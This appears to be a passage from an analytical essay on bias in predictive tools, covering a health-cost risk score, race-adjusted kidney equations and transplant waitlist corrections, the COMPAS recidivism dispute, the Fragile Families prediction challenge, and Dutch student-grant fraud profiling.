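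The bias came from the difference between costs and illness. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients. Their costs were lower for inpatient surgery and specialists, but higher for emergency visits and dialysis. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty is one cause, because it makes it harder to get to a clinic or take time off work, even for people with insurance. They suggest that race may also affect care directly, through how doctors treat Black patients and how much those patients trust doctors. In one trial they cite, Black patients randomly assigned to a Black doctor accepted more of the recommended preventive care than those assigned to a White doctor. Whatever the mix of causes, an accurate forecast of costs will tend to rank Black patients below equally ill White patients.

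### Changing only the target

The researchers then trained three new models on the hospital's data, using the same method for each and excluding race. One predicted total costs, another predicted avoidable costs (those from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted how many chronic conditions would flare up during the year. They tested the models on a third of the data, held back from training, and looked at the patients at or above each model's 97th percentile.

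| Target | Share of all costs in the top group | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The share of Black patients in the top group nearly doubled when the target changed from total costs to chronic conditions, although the training method stayed the same. However, the new top group accounted for 12.1% of all costs instead of 16.5%, which matters to an insurer that runs the program mainly to save money. Predicting avoidable costs looks like a reasonable compromise, since these programs work mainly by preventing the crises that put people in hospital.

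The experiment did not vary the model class, so it cannot show directly that a more complex model would have done no better. But even a perfect predictor of costs would rank patients by their actual costs, and Black patients cost less than equally ill White patients. A more complex model could predict costs more accurately, but it would still not rank patients by illness. The new cost model fits this account. The team had tailored it to the hospital's own patients, and its top group was 14.1% Black, compared with 17.7% for the commercial score, though the two figures come from different subsets of the data. The harm came from using cost as the target, and a better algorithm for predicting cost would probably have preserved it.

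Doctors could have corrected the ranking, because enrollment depended largely on how they responded to the scores. About 1.3% of the sample enrolled, and 19.2% of those patients were Black. Choosing randomly among patients with similar scores would have produced 18.3%, a difference small enough to be chance. If doctors had picked the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions at each score level, the share would have been 26.9%. Deployment autonomy was fairly low at this hospital, but the doctors' involvement did little to reduce the bias.

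The researchers contacted the manufacturer only after finishing their analysis. The manufacturer repeated the analysis on a national dataset of 3,695,943 commercially insured patients and confirmed the result. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The two teams then tried a target that combined health with costs, keeping the same inputs and training process, and the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. The reduction came from an experiment on the manufacturer's data and does not show that any hospital's rankings had changed. In 2019 the teams still only hoped to include an improved version in a later release.

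The study measured who got priority for the program. It did not follow patients to see whether missing the program damaged their health. How much harm missing it did depends on how well care management works, and Obermeyer and colleagues say only that health systems widely consider it effective.

### A multiplier for race

The glomerular filtration rate, or GFR, is the amount of fluid the kidneys filter, in milliliters per minute for a standard body size. It is usually above 90 in a healthy young adult. Measuring it directly requires injecting a tracer and taking several timed urine and blood samples, so doctors usually estimate it from creatinine, a waste product of muscle that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail.

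*A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* (2026) traces the race term to 1999, when researchers published MDRD, the first widely used equation. They justified the term by stating that Black people have greater muscle mass on average. A simplified version in 2000 had four inputs (creatinine, age, sex and race), as did the CKD-EPI equation that replaced it in 2009. MDRD raised a Black patient's estimate by 21.2% and CKD-EPI raised it by 15.9%, according to *Systematic review of international studies evaluating MDRD and CKD-EPI*.

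The developers' studies did find that Black participants had higher creatinine, on average, than other participants with the same measured GFR. There was much weaker evidence that muscle mass explained the difference. A difference between group averages also may not hold for an individual, especially a frail patient with advanced kidney disease.

The multiplier mattered most near a cutoff. In the United States, patients can start to accrue waiting time for a kidney transplant once their GFR falls below 20, according to *Care of Adults with Advanced Chronic Kidney Disease*. For a 60-year-old White man with a creatinine level of 3.48 milligrams per deciliter, the 2009 equation gives an estimate of 18, so he can start to accrue time. For a Black man with the same age and creatinine level, the equation multiplies that estimate by 1.159 to get 20.9, so he cannot accrue time until his kidneys get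 worse.

A Black patient's estimate before the multiplier had to fall to about 17.3 (20 divided by 1.159) to qualify, while everyone else qualified at 20. Waiting time also begins to accrue when a patient starts dialysis, so the multiplier mainly deprived Black patients of the time they could have accrued before then.

*Association of the Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate With vs Without a Coefficient* (Zelnick, Leca and colleagues, 2021) estimated the delay from the records of 1,616 Black adults with chronic kidney disease whose estimates began at 20 or above. During the study, 462 of them fell below 20 with the multiplier, and 589 would have without it. The multiplier lengthened the median time to reach the cutoff by 1.9 years, from 12.0 to 13.9.

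### The 2021 equation and the dispute over accuracy

In July 2020 the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology set up a joint task force on the use of race. It worked for ten months, and according to *Kidney Function Assessment in African American Patients* it recommended that every American laboratory switch immediately to a new version of CKD-EPI without race. The equation appears in *Role of Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate in Clinical Research*:

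GFR = 142 × min(Scr/κ, 1)^α × max(Scr/κ, 1)^(−1.200) × 0.9938^age × 1.012 if female

Scr is the creatinine level. For men κ is 0.9 and α is −0.302, and for women κ is 0.7 and α is −0.241. When creatinine is above κ, the "min" term equals 1 and has no effect. For the two men in the example, Scr/κ is 3.48/0.9, or 3.87, and the estimate is 142 × 3.87^(−1.2) × 0.9938^60 = 19.3.

Both men now qualify, but the White man's estimate has risen from 18 to 19.3. A White man of the same age whose old estimate was 19 would now get 20.3 and no longer qualify, so the new equation moved some errors from one group to another.

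The study that introduced the equation, *New Creatinine and Cystatin C Based Equations to Estimate GFR* (2021), measured these errors in 4,050 people, 14.3% of them Black.

| Equation | Median error for Black people | Median error for others |
|---|---|---|
| 2009, with the race multiplier | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high |
| 2009, with the multiplier deleted | 7.1 too low | 0.5 too high |
| 2021, refitted without race | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high |

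Deleting the multiplier produced the largest error, and some hospitals had done this before the new equation was available. Refitting the equation roughly halved this error for Black patients but increased the error for everyone else. The difference between the two groups' errors also grew, from 3.2 under the old equation to 7.5 under the new one. Equations without race that combined creatinine with cystatin C, a blood protein that also rises as the kidneys fail, were more accurate, and their errors were more similar across the two groups. But the cystatin C test costs more, and fewer laboratories offer it.

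The switch also affects diagnosis. *Comparison of three creatinine-based equations to predict adverse outcome* cites a projection that it would lower the estimated number of Americans with chronic kidney disease from 29.6 million to 26.9 million. The number falls because the new equation raises estimates of kidney function for people who are not Black, who are a large majority. According to *CYSTATIN C*, Europe's federation of clinical laboratories has kept the 2009 equation, which is more accurate than the new one for people who are not Black, and reports no separate values for Black patients.

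Coots, Linn and colleagues, in *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms*, object to the case against the multiplier. They point out that it was meant to make estimates accurate for both groups, and that estimates without race typically make Black patients look sicker than they are, which can lead to wrong diagnoses and unnecessary treatment. They accept that policymakers may want to give Black patients higher priority for scarce kidneys, but argue that policymakers should confront this trade-off directly instead of relying on an equation that underestimates kidney function.

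I find this argument stronger for diagnosis than for the transplant cutoff. Zelnick and colleagues compared the 2009 equation with direct measurements in Black patients. When measured GFR was between 20 and 25, the average estimate was 5.1 too high with the multiplier and 1.3 too high without it. When measured GFR was between 40 and 45, the average estimate was almost exactly right with the multiplier and 5.9 too low without it. Deleting the multiplier therefore made the estimates more accurate near the cutoff but less accurate further from it.

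Any imprecise estimate would produce some of this pattern, because such estimates tend to be too high for people with the lowest true values and too low for those with the highest. The group near the cutoff also included only 44 people. Other results are less favorable to removing race. *Race, Genetic Ancestry, and Estimating Kidney Function in CKD* (2021) studied 1,248 adults with kidney disease and found that omitting race made the estimates for Black participants less accurate, with a median underestimate of 3.99. In Zelnick and colleagues' data, an equation that used cystatin C and no race term brought 448 patients below 20, slightly fewer than the equation with the race multiplier.

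A review of the American evidence, *Bias and Accuracy of Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in the US* (2024), found large differences between studies. Among 23 tests of equations in Black patients, five found that the equation overestimated kidney function and nine found that it underestimated it. Creatinine equations with a race term tended to overestimate. No equation in this dispute is accurate enough to make a strict cutoff at 20 safe for an individual patient.

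### Race in other clinical equations

Doctors have had similar arguments about other formulas, several of which Coots and colleagues review. One calculator estimated a woman's chance of a successful vaginal birth after an earlier cesarean, and gave Black and Hispanic women lower chances than otherwise similar White women. Critics feared that doctors would steer Black and Hispanic women toward another cesarean. The calculator's developers have since produced a version without race that is about as accurate overall, but they did not report its accuracy for each racial group.

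A score for patients in hospital with heart failure gives Black patients a lower estimated risk of death, which could direct intensive care away from them. Seeing a cardiologist is a common route to specialist admission, and Black patients were less likely to have seen one beforehand. The Black patients whose data went into the score may therefore have had better access to care than most.

Removing race from a formula does not always lead to more treatment for Black patients. The American Heart Association's PREVENT equations for heart disease leave race out and can use a measure of deprivation in the patient's neighborhood. Coots and colleagues cite an estimate that switching to them would make about 17 million adults ineligible for statins or blood pressure drugs, including a larger proportion of Black adults than of White adults. The older equations overestimated risk in every racial group,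 so some of these people may be better off without the drugs.

Coots and colleagues recommend judging such changes by their consequences for patients. In their example, a diabetes risk model without race was badly miscalibrated, yet 94% of people got the same screening recommendation from it as from a model with race. The total benefit was only 0.2% lower, because most people whose recommendation changed were close to the threshold, where screening does about as much good as harm. This reasoning does not apply to the transplant list, because a patient just above the cutoff of 20 is losing waiting time, possibly years of it.

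KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026) reports that in recent years more specialties and institutions have stopped using tools that take race into account.

### Restoring lost waiting time

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network, which sets the rules for the American transplant list, barred programs from using race-based GFR estimates in July 2022. The ban did not correct waiting times that already reflected the old formula, so in January 2023 the network gave every kidney program a year to review its whole list and request corrections for eligible Black candidates.

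According to *Monitor Ongoing eGFR Modification Policy Requirements* (Poff, 2025), programs look for evidence that a candidate would have qualified earlier under a race-neutral estimate, for example in their own records or those of outside laboratories and dialysis centers. They submit this evidence to the network, which decides whether to adjust the waiting time. Programs must also check every new candidate. Since September 2025, they have had to keep written procedures for this search and tell candidates the outcome within ten business days of receiving it.

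In the first year, 32% of Black candidates' listings received a correction, according to CU Anschutz, the University of Colorado's medical campus. HealthDay's *Wait Time Modification Policy Tied to Increase in Kidney Transplants* (2026) summarizes the latest national count, from a study by Khazanchi and colleagues. Between January 2023 and June 2025, 21,119 candidates received corrections. The median gain was 1.7 years of credited waiting time, and the total was 51,061 years. The average was therefore 2.4 years, so some candidates must have gained much more than the median.

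The same study compared transplant rates before and after the policy among 181,314 candidates, 31.1% of them Black. When the policy began, transplants rose by 5.3 per 1,000 listings among Black candidates and did not change significantly among others. A general increase in transplants would have raised the rate for other candidates too, so the policy is the likely cause, although the study was not randomized. Surgeons told Lapid, a Reuters reporter, that some patients who had spent years on dialysis received a kidney within months of their reassessment.

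The total of 51,061 years is an uncertain measure of the harm. If race-neutral estimates are too low for Black patients, some corrections restored more time than the multiplier had removed. But the total leaves out people who died before the correction or never reached the list, so it may be too small.

The correction depends on records of race, because only candidates the network lists as Black are eligible. Khazanchi and colleagues warn that recent efforts to stop collecting race and ethnicity data in the US Renal Data System, the national database on kidney disease, would make the remaining inequalities harder to monitor.

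### Who found and corrected the errors

Academic researchers were able to find the error in the cost score because they had its inputs, its target and the patients' later health records, which outsiders rarely get for a commercial product. The manufacturer began work on a fix after the researchers approached it, and the researchers took no payment for their part.

Journals had published the kidney multiplier and anyone could check the arithmetic, but it remained in standard equations from 1999 to 2021. By 2017 at least one university health system was challenging race-based kidney care, according to Interwell Health's *Changes Underway May Shorten Black Americans Wait Time for a Kidney Transplant*. The professional societies then recommended a new equation, and the transplant network required race-neutral estimates for its own purposes.

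Patients also sued over the formula. One man, who had waited more than five years for a kidney, brought a case against a hospital affiliate and the United Network for Organ Sharing (UNOS), the nonprofit that runs the transplant system (Becker's Hospital Review, *Man sues UNOS, Cedars-Sinai over alleged racial bias in transplant priority*). UNOS's board had already concluded that the multiplier led to "a systemic underestimation of kidney disease severity for many Black patients". By October 2024, UNOS faced at least ten lawsuits over the formula (Robinson, 2024, *Patients Sue UNOS, Hospitals Over Race-Based Calculation for Transplant Eligibility*).

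Neither correction involved an AI-specific rule. The manufacturer acted voluntarily, and the transplant network used its existing authority over the waiting list. The federal rule against discrimination through patient care tools came in 2024, after the network had ordered its corrections.

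## Recidivism scores and how little added complexity improved them

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a commercial risk score that many American courts use to estimate the chance that a defendant will commit another crime, known as recidivism. Unlike the kidney equations, its formula is secret. Dartmouth's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018) reports that COMPAS has assessed more than a million people since 1998. Researchers have compared it with untrained people, a two-input regression and more complex models, and found only small differences in accuracy.

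### How courts use COMPAS

Equivant, formerly Northpointe, sells COMPAS and supplies a 137-item questionnaire. According to *Understanding risk with FOTRES?*, the questions include whether a defendant's parents have ever been to jail and how many of the defendant's friends take illegal drugs. The software converts the answers and the criminal record into scores from 1 to 10. A score of 1 to 4 counts as low risk, 5 to 7 medium, and 8 to 10 high.

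Broward County, Florida, mainly uses the scores to decide whether to release defendants before trial. *Algorithmic fairness* notes that judges and parole boards elsewhere consult risk scores when they set sentence lengths or decide on early release. A person makes the final decision, so deployment autonomy is nominally low.

COMPAS is opaque because it is proprietary. In 2016 the defendant Loomis argued before the Wisconsin Supreme Court that sentencing with a secret formula violated due process. The court rejected the claim because the score was only advisory, but it required reports containing a COMPAS score to warn judges that the developer had not disclosed how the formula weighs the factors. The law professor Brandon Garrett objected that a judge who can't see the formula understands the score no better than the defense does.

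*Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2020) explains that judges need to know how much a defendant's age and record contributed to a risk score. Without that information, a judge can't tell how much to adjust the score for something it ignores, such as the defendant having just entered a drug treatment program. The company behind COMPAS responds that every agency using it has full access to its variables and logic, but defendants don't have that access.

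### The dispute over racial bias

In 2016 the news organization ProPublica compared COMPAS scores from Broward County with whether the defendants reoffended. Its report, *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, covers 7,214 people scored before trial in 2013 and 2014. It counts any new arrest within two years as reoffending, apart from minor matters such as traffic tickets, and treats a medium or high score as a prediction that the person would reoffend. The percentages below come from its counts.

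| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended | 51% | 39% |
| Rated medium or high | 59% | 35% |
| False positive rate (rated medium or high, among those who did not reoffend) | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate (rated low, among those who reoffended) | 28% | 48% |
| Positive predictive value (reoffended, among those rated medium or high) | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased because, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as White defendants to get a medium or high score. Northpointe replied that the scores were equally calibrated, meaning that a given score corresponded to about the same chance of reoffending for Black and White defendants. The last row of the table broadly supports Northpointe's claim.

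Both claims can be true because the two groups had different base rates (the share of people who reoffended). Suppose a score has only two levels, high and low. In both groups, 60% of people rated high and 30% of people rated low reoffend, so the score is perfectly calibrated. Each group has 1,000 members, but 600 people in group A are rated high, compared with 300 in group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
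|---|---|---|
| Rated high and reoffend | 360 | 180 |
| Rated high and do not reoffend | 240 | 120 |
| Rated low and reoffend | 120 | 210 |
| Rated low and do not reoffend | 280 | 490 |
| Base rate | 48% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 240 of 520, or 46% | 120 of 610, or 20% |
| False negative rate | 120 of 480, or 25% | 210 of 390, or 54% |

The error rates differ about as much as they did in Broward County, although a high rating means exactly the same thing in each group. The general relationship, with b for the base rate and PPV for the positive predictive value, is:

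false positive rate = b / (1 − b) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × sensitivity

As a share of everyone scored, the true positives equal the base rate, b, times the sensitivity. Multiplying this by (1 − PPV) / PPV gives the false positives, and dividing those by 1 − b, the share of people who do not reoffend, gives the false positive rate. For group A, that rate is 0.48/0.52 × 0.4/0.6 × 0.75, or 46%.

If two groups have the same positive predictive value but different base rates, their false positive and false negative rates can't both match unless the model produces no false positives or identifies no one who reoffends. Holsinger, Lowenkamp and colleagues use this result in *A Rejoinder to Dressel and Farid* to argue that unequal error rates are not evidence of a biased instrument. The result holds for yes-or-no predictions from any model, so replacing COMPAS with a neural network would not remove the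 conflict. A court could equalize the error rates by using a different threshold for each race, but it would then treat people with the same estimated risk differently.

A judge reading one person's score needs it to be calibrated, but calibration does not reduce the harm a false positive does to someone who would not have reoffended. In Broward County, among people who would not have reoffended, a larger share of Black people than white people received false positives.

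*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that the dataset included too many reoffenders because of a mistake with the cutoff for screening dates. Correcting the mistake lowers the overall rate of reoffending from 45.1% to 36.2% and changes the positive predictive values. The false positive and false negative rates hardly change, so ProPublica's main finding still holds.

The other problem is that COMPAS's developers and critics both used arrests as a proxy for crime. If police are more likely to arrest Black people for the same conduct, a score can be equally well calibrated for arrests among Black and white defendants and still overstate the risk that Black defendants will commit crimes.

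### Two inputs and a crowd of strangers

A more accurate model would make fewer mistakes about everyone, which would reduce the conflict even if it didn't remove it. *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism* (Dressel and Farid, 2018) tested whether COMPAS was more accurate than much simpler methods.

The researchers drew 1,000 defendants at random from ProPublica's data and recruited participants through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks. Each participant read short descriptions of 50 defendants, which gave their age, sex, current charge and criminal record, and predicted whether each would reoffend within two years. After each answer, the participant learned whether it was correct. Twenty people judged each defendant, so the researchers could also take a majority vote.

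They then fitted logistic regressions to the same data. One used seven inputs, as the descriptions did, and another used only age and the number of prior convictions.

| Method | Share of predictions that were correct |
|---|---|
| Participants, on average | 62% |
| COMPAS | 65% |
| Regression with seven inputs | 67% |
| Majority vote of 20 participants | 67% |
| Regression with age and prior convictions | 67% |

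About 48% of the 1,000 defendants reoffended, so predicting that no one would reoffend would have been right 52% of the time. All five methods did better than that, but each was still wrong about at least a third of the defendants. Telling a separate group of participants each defendant's race made little difference to the majority vote. In an *Atlantic* article that also appeared in Route Fifty as *A Popular Algorithm Is No Better at Predicting Crimes Than Random People* (2018), Farid called the two-input result "kind of obvious", since young people with many convictions are at high risk.

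### How many inputs COMPAS has

Dressel and Farid described COMPAS as a model with 137 features. In its *Official Response to Science Advances*, equivant called this a serious error. It said that the risk score has only six inputs, and that most of the questionnaire assesses what help a defendant needs, such as treatment or job training.

Other evidence supports the company's claim that 137 is too high, though the correct number depends on what counts as an input. According to Rudin and colleagues, the score for violent reoffending uses up to 26 of the 137 items. The company's guide for practitioners gives a formula for that score with five terms, but some, such as "history of violence", combine several answers. When Rudin and colleagues pointed out that the formula did not fit the Florida data, the company replied that the formula was an informal description. Rudin and colleagues also understood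 the company to claim that COMPAS is a logistic regression with a few transformed inputs.

If COMPAS has six inputs and a plain functional form, Dressel and Farid compared one simple statistical model with an even simpler one, and their study offers little evidence about complex models. Outsiders have also argued for years over whether COMPAS has 6, 26 or 137 inputs, and a regulator would have to settle that question before knowing whether a complexity-based rule applied.

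equivant also objected that the researchers had probably developed and tested the two-input model on the same data. This is unlikely to explain the result, because a regression with two inputs has only three parameters and thousands of cases to fit them to. Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, fitted a similarly small regression to 6,214 of the Broward defendants and tested it on the other 1,000. It was right 68% of the time, compared with 65% for COMPAS.

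The company's request for external validation is a stronger objection. A regression fitted to Broward County's own defendants has an advantage there over a product sold across the country, and it might predict less accurately in another state.

Comparisons that hold the data fixed give better evidence on the effect of complexity. In *Can nonexperts really emulate statistical learning methods?*, Bansak (2018) compared a logistic regression with gradient-boosted trees on the same seven inputs, evaluating each 1,000 times. The trees' probabilities were slightly closer to the actual rates of reoffending. Drawing on several earlier studies, Rudin and colleagues write that even the most powerful black-box models do not seem to predict recidivism better than very simple rules.

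They give an example of such a rule, which an algorithm found in the data. It predicts an arrest for men aged 19 or 20, for anyone aged 21 or 22 with two or three prior offenses, and for anyone with more than three. They don't recommend that courts use it, but a defendant could read, check and dispute it.

### Where the human result breaks down

Press coverage of Dressel and Farid's study focused on the finding that strangers on the internet could match the software. Later work showed that this result depended heavily on how the researchers had set up the task.

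Holsinger and colleagues, who say they have no ties to COMPAS or its owner, argue that the participants had an unfair advantage. The descriptions contained almost only good predictors of reoffending, while judges also have to consider lawyers' arguments, victims' statements and a lot of irrelevant detail. Participants also got immediate feedback, which judges rarely get. Even so, individual participants did slightly worse than COMPAS, and the difference was statistically significant. Only the pooled vote of 20 people matched it, and courts don't usually use panels of that size to decide bail.

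Lin and colleagues tested these objections with 645 new participants. Under conditions close to the original ones, participants were 64% accurate and COMPAS was 65% accurate, almost the same result as before. They then asked participants to predict which defendants would reoffend violently, which only 11% did. COMPAS was right 89% of the time. Participants were right 83% of the time with feedback and 60% without it. Those without feedback did worse because they greatly overestimated the risk, even though the researchers had told them in the instructions how rare violent reoffending was.

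A rule predicting that nobody would commit a violent crime would also score 89%, so Lin and colleagues also examined how well each method ranked people. They used records from an older instrument, the Level of Service Inventory–Revised (LSI-R), which covers education, employment, drug use and other matters. In one group of 1,954 people on probation, 9% returned to prison or jail. The half that participants ranked as riskiest contained 58% of those who returned, compared with an average of 50% for a random half. The half that the LSI-R ranked as riskiest contained 74%, and the half ranked as riskiest by a logistic regression that Lin and colleagues fitted to the same information contained 80%.

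The regression ranked people better when it had the ten additional factors, while the participants hardly improved. Two inputs are therefore not always enough. But the gain didn't require a complex functional form, since the model was still a logistic regression.

Bansak's comparison also favored the statistical models over the crowd. When nearly all 20 participants agreed about a defendant, they were wrong more often than their agreement would suggest. Both the regression and the trees produced more reliable probabilities, and a court needs reliable probabilities to set different thresholds for supervision and detention.

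### The Fragile Families Challenge

Recidivism might be an unusual case, with crude records and only a few useful inputs. The Fragile Families Challenge tested complex models on much richer data, from a study that interviewed more than 4,200 American families six times over 15 years. The organizers gave research teams thousands of variables about each family and asked them to predict six outcomes when the child was 15. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) lists school grades, perseverance and material hardship in the household among these outcomes. The others were eviction, a parent's layoff and a parent's participation in job training.

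The organizers withheld some of the outcomes and used them to score the predictions. They compared the entries with a benchmark linear or logistic regression that used four inputs.

*Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik and colleagues, 2020) reports the results from 160 teams. The best predictions were not very accurate and only slightly better than the benchmark's. The size of the error depended strongly on the family and only weakly on the team's technique.

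Some of the outcomes were rare, which makes the size of the gap hard to interpret. *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach for quantifying predictive accuracy* notes that 6% of the families in the training data had been evicted, while 21% had experienced a layoff, and argues that the original study's accuracy measure is hard to compare across outcomes like these. This is a reason for caution about which outcome was easiest to predict, but the improvements over the benchmark were still small.

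Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, interviewed 40 of the families in depth to learn why the predictions had failed. They suggest that the sources of unpredictability they found may apply broadly. If a teenager's grades fall because a parent becomes ill after the last survey interview, the illness isn't in the data, and no model, however complex, can recover it.

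### What newer studies add

In *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds*, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) studied the same families as the Challenge, using hundreds of outcomes and thousands of machine learning models for each. Most outcomes were hard to predict, which answers the possible objection that the Challenge's organizers happened to choose six unpredictable ones. Some outcomes were much easier to predict than others, but even for the easiest, the complex procedure typically did little better than a simple one.

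This is strong evidence that the choice of outcomes did not drive the original result. It is weaker as independent confirmation, because both studies used the same survey and Salganik worked on both.

Another objection is that 4,200 families are too few for complex models, which often need large amounts of data. *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data* (2026) reports that births remained difficult to predict even with a register of a whole population, which has far more people than any survey. A future model might still find patterns that the current ones miss, but neither larger datasets nor thousands of fitted models have yet produced the large gains we would expect if the objections were right.

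### Accuracy and harm

If simple and complex models predict an outcome about equally well, the kind of model a court uses is a poor guide to how much harm its decisions do. In ProPublica's data, COMPAS misclassified 2,498 of the 7,214 defendants. A model with 67% accuracy would have misclassified about 2,380, roughly 120 fewer.

The harm from those errors depends much more on what the court does with the score. Among the defendants rated medium or high, 1,282 did not reoffend within two years. A court that jailed everyone with those ratings until trial would have jailed all 1,282. If it had only sent them reminders of their court dates, the same errors would have done them almost no harm.

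Small differences in accuracy matter to the people affected, and 120 fewer mistakes would be a good reason to prefer the better model if it had no other drawbacks. But both models would be wrong about thousands of people, so the difference is a poor reason to review one strictly and exempt the other.

This argument applies to outcomes that are hard to predict from tables of facts about a person's life. Age and prior convictions are useful summaries, and a regression can simply add up their effects. But a single pixel in an X-ray means almost nothing, and a tumor may appear anywhere, so a model has to recognize combinations of pixels that a plain regression would miss. The same is true of words in a text. Complex models have brought large improvements in recognizing images, predicting the structure of proteins and forecasting the weather.

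It is less clear how much complex models help with dense clinical data. In the intensive-care records that Lukas studied, a neural network at first ranked patients far better than a logistic regression, but lost most of that advantage when tested on later patients. A recidivism tool that analyzed police reports or recorded interviews might gain more from a complex model than COMPAS would, because much of the information would be in the wording.

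## Dutch fraud profiling at three levels of complexity

The recidivism studies compared simple and complex models on the same defendants. Dutch public bodies offer a rougher comparison, because they used very different models to choose whose benefits to investigate. From 2012 to 2023 the national student-grant agency, DUO (Dienst Uitvoering Onderwijs), used a hand-made score based on three facts about each student. Rotterdam ranked people on welfare using gradient-boosted trees with 315 inputs, and Amsterdam tested a model it had designed to be readable and fair. The evidence on DUO is by far the best, because auditors could compare its decisions with national statistics on students' origins.

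### The student-grant score

Dutch students receive a larger grant if they live away from their parents. For a vocational student in 2024, the difference was about €206 a month. Amnesty International's *Profiled Without Protection* traces DUO's checks to a 2009 newspaper report about students who abused the larger grant. The government promised tougher enforcement. According to a minister's answer to the lower house of parliament, DUO developed its selection model with several municipalities and their fraud investigators in a pilot before a new law took effect in 2012.

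The full formula appears in a paper by Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*:

score = education factor × (points for age and distance + adjustment)

The education factor is 1.2 for the two lowest levels of vocational education, 1.1 for the two higher levels, 1.0 for higher professional education and 0.8 for university. The points come from a table and are higher for younger students and those who live closer to their parents. The adjustment adds at most 30 points for some students aged 21 or over, depending partly on how long they have lived away from home. It is zero in the examples below.

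| Student | Points for age and distance | Score at university | Score at the lowest vocational levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 18, parents 500 metres away | 100 | 80 | 120 |
| Aged 19, parents 7 km away | 65 | 52 | 78 |
| Aged 22, parents 100 km away | 15 | 12 | 18 |

DUO treated a score of 60 or more as high risk. Whether the 19-year-old reaches that score depends only on the type of education. Students whose parents' address was unknown scored 0 and went into a separate category.

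DUO employees worked through the list in order of score and chose whom to visit, but the score itself did not stop anyone's grant. Amnesty International reports that they looked for students who lived with relatives, or in homes with many residents for the floor area, and passed over those who lived alone, in student housing or with a partner. A private contractor then made an unannounced visit and could ask to see cupboards and clothes. If nobody was home, the contractor could question the neighbours. DUO read the contractor's report and decided whether the student had misused the grant.

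Deployment autonomy was therefore low, but the penalty was heavy and the standard of proof was weak. Since December 2011, DUO had only needed to show it was plausible that a student did not live at the registered address. It could then reclaim about €2,000 for each year and add a fine of up to half the reclaimed amount, or the full amount for a repeat offence.

### What the national statistics revealed

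In June 2023 a group of Dutch news organisations reported that 32 lawyers had represented 376 students in disputes with DUO, and that 367 of the students had a migration background. These students were not a random sample of those DUO had checked, and the lawyers had judged their clients' backgrounds. But the figure was extreme enough that the education minister immediately suspended the profile and ordered random checks instead.

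DUO did not record students' ethnicity, so the first official inquiry had to use indirect evidence. Times Higher Education's *Compensation call after students with ‘non-Dutch’ names targeted* (2024) describes how the ministry relied on surnames and the make-up of neighbourhoods. Better evidence came in May 2024, when Statistics Netherlands matched DUO's records to its own data on country of birth. It returned only totals for groups of students, rounded to the nearest ten, and withheld the smallest groups. The auditors could then track the whole population's make-up through each stage without learning any individual's origin.

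Algorithm Audit, a Dutch foundation that tests algorithms, reports the results in *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024). It counts a student as having a non-European migration background if the student or at least one parent was born outside Europe.

| Stage, 2014 | Students | Share with a non-European migration background |
|---|---|---|
| Received the larger grant | 248,650 | 22.0% |
| Scored as high risk | 42,800 | 36.0% |
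| Received a home visit | 2,810 | 63.2% |
| Visited, no misuse established | 1,570 | 45.5% |
| Visited, misuse established | 1,240 | 86.3% |

Students with a non-European background were 2.0 times as likely as students of Dutch origin to get a high-risk score, and 6.2 times as likely to be on the list for a visit. They were also 3.0 times as likely to have a visit that established no misuse.

Two of the three factors, education level and distance from parents, caused the profile's bias. In the lowest vocational levels, 63.3% of students had a non-European background, compared with 13.2% at university. The share was above 40% among students who lived within a kilometre of their parents and 11.1% among those more than 50 km away. Age partly offset this bias, because students with a non-European background were older on average and the profile gave older students fewer points.

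### Separating the profile from the staff

Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* (2024) attributes the figure of 6.2 to manual selection, as does the audit's own summary. This overstates what the staff added, because the figure compares the chance of selection among all grant recipients and so includes the effect of the profile that had put some students near the top of the list.

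A fairer measure compares students within the same risk category. Among those with a high-risk score, students with a non-European background were 5.5 times as likely to be selected as students of Dutch origin, and among those with a lower score, 1.8 times as likely.

The audit's totals can also be used to estimate the effect of the staff's choices within each risk category. Staff selected about 2,400 students from the high-risk category, 640 from the lower ones and 140 whose risk was unknown. (These add up to more than 2,810, probably because some visits could not take place.) If staff had chosen at random within each category, about 32% of the selected students would have had a non-European background, compared with the actual share of about 63%. The profile therefore accounts for the rise from 22% to 32%, and whatever happened during manual selection accounts for most of the rise from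 32% to 63%.

This calculation is slightly unfair to the staff. They worked down the list by score, so the profile could still affect whom they chose within the high-risk category. But even among students in the lowest vocational levels who lived within a kilometre of their parents, 57.5% had a non-European background, compared with 73.9% of the high-risk students whom the staff selected. The order of the list can't easily explain a figure that high.

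The staff's instructions probably explain some of the bias. NL Times' *Dutch education agency indirectly discriminated against students with diverse background* (2024) reports that students with a migration background were less likely to live in student houses, which DUO considered low risk. An official could follow the instructions without prejudice and still select more of these students. Algorithm Audit found no sign that individual officials' prejudice caused the bias, but it did not investigate the cause.

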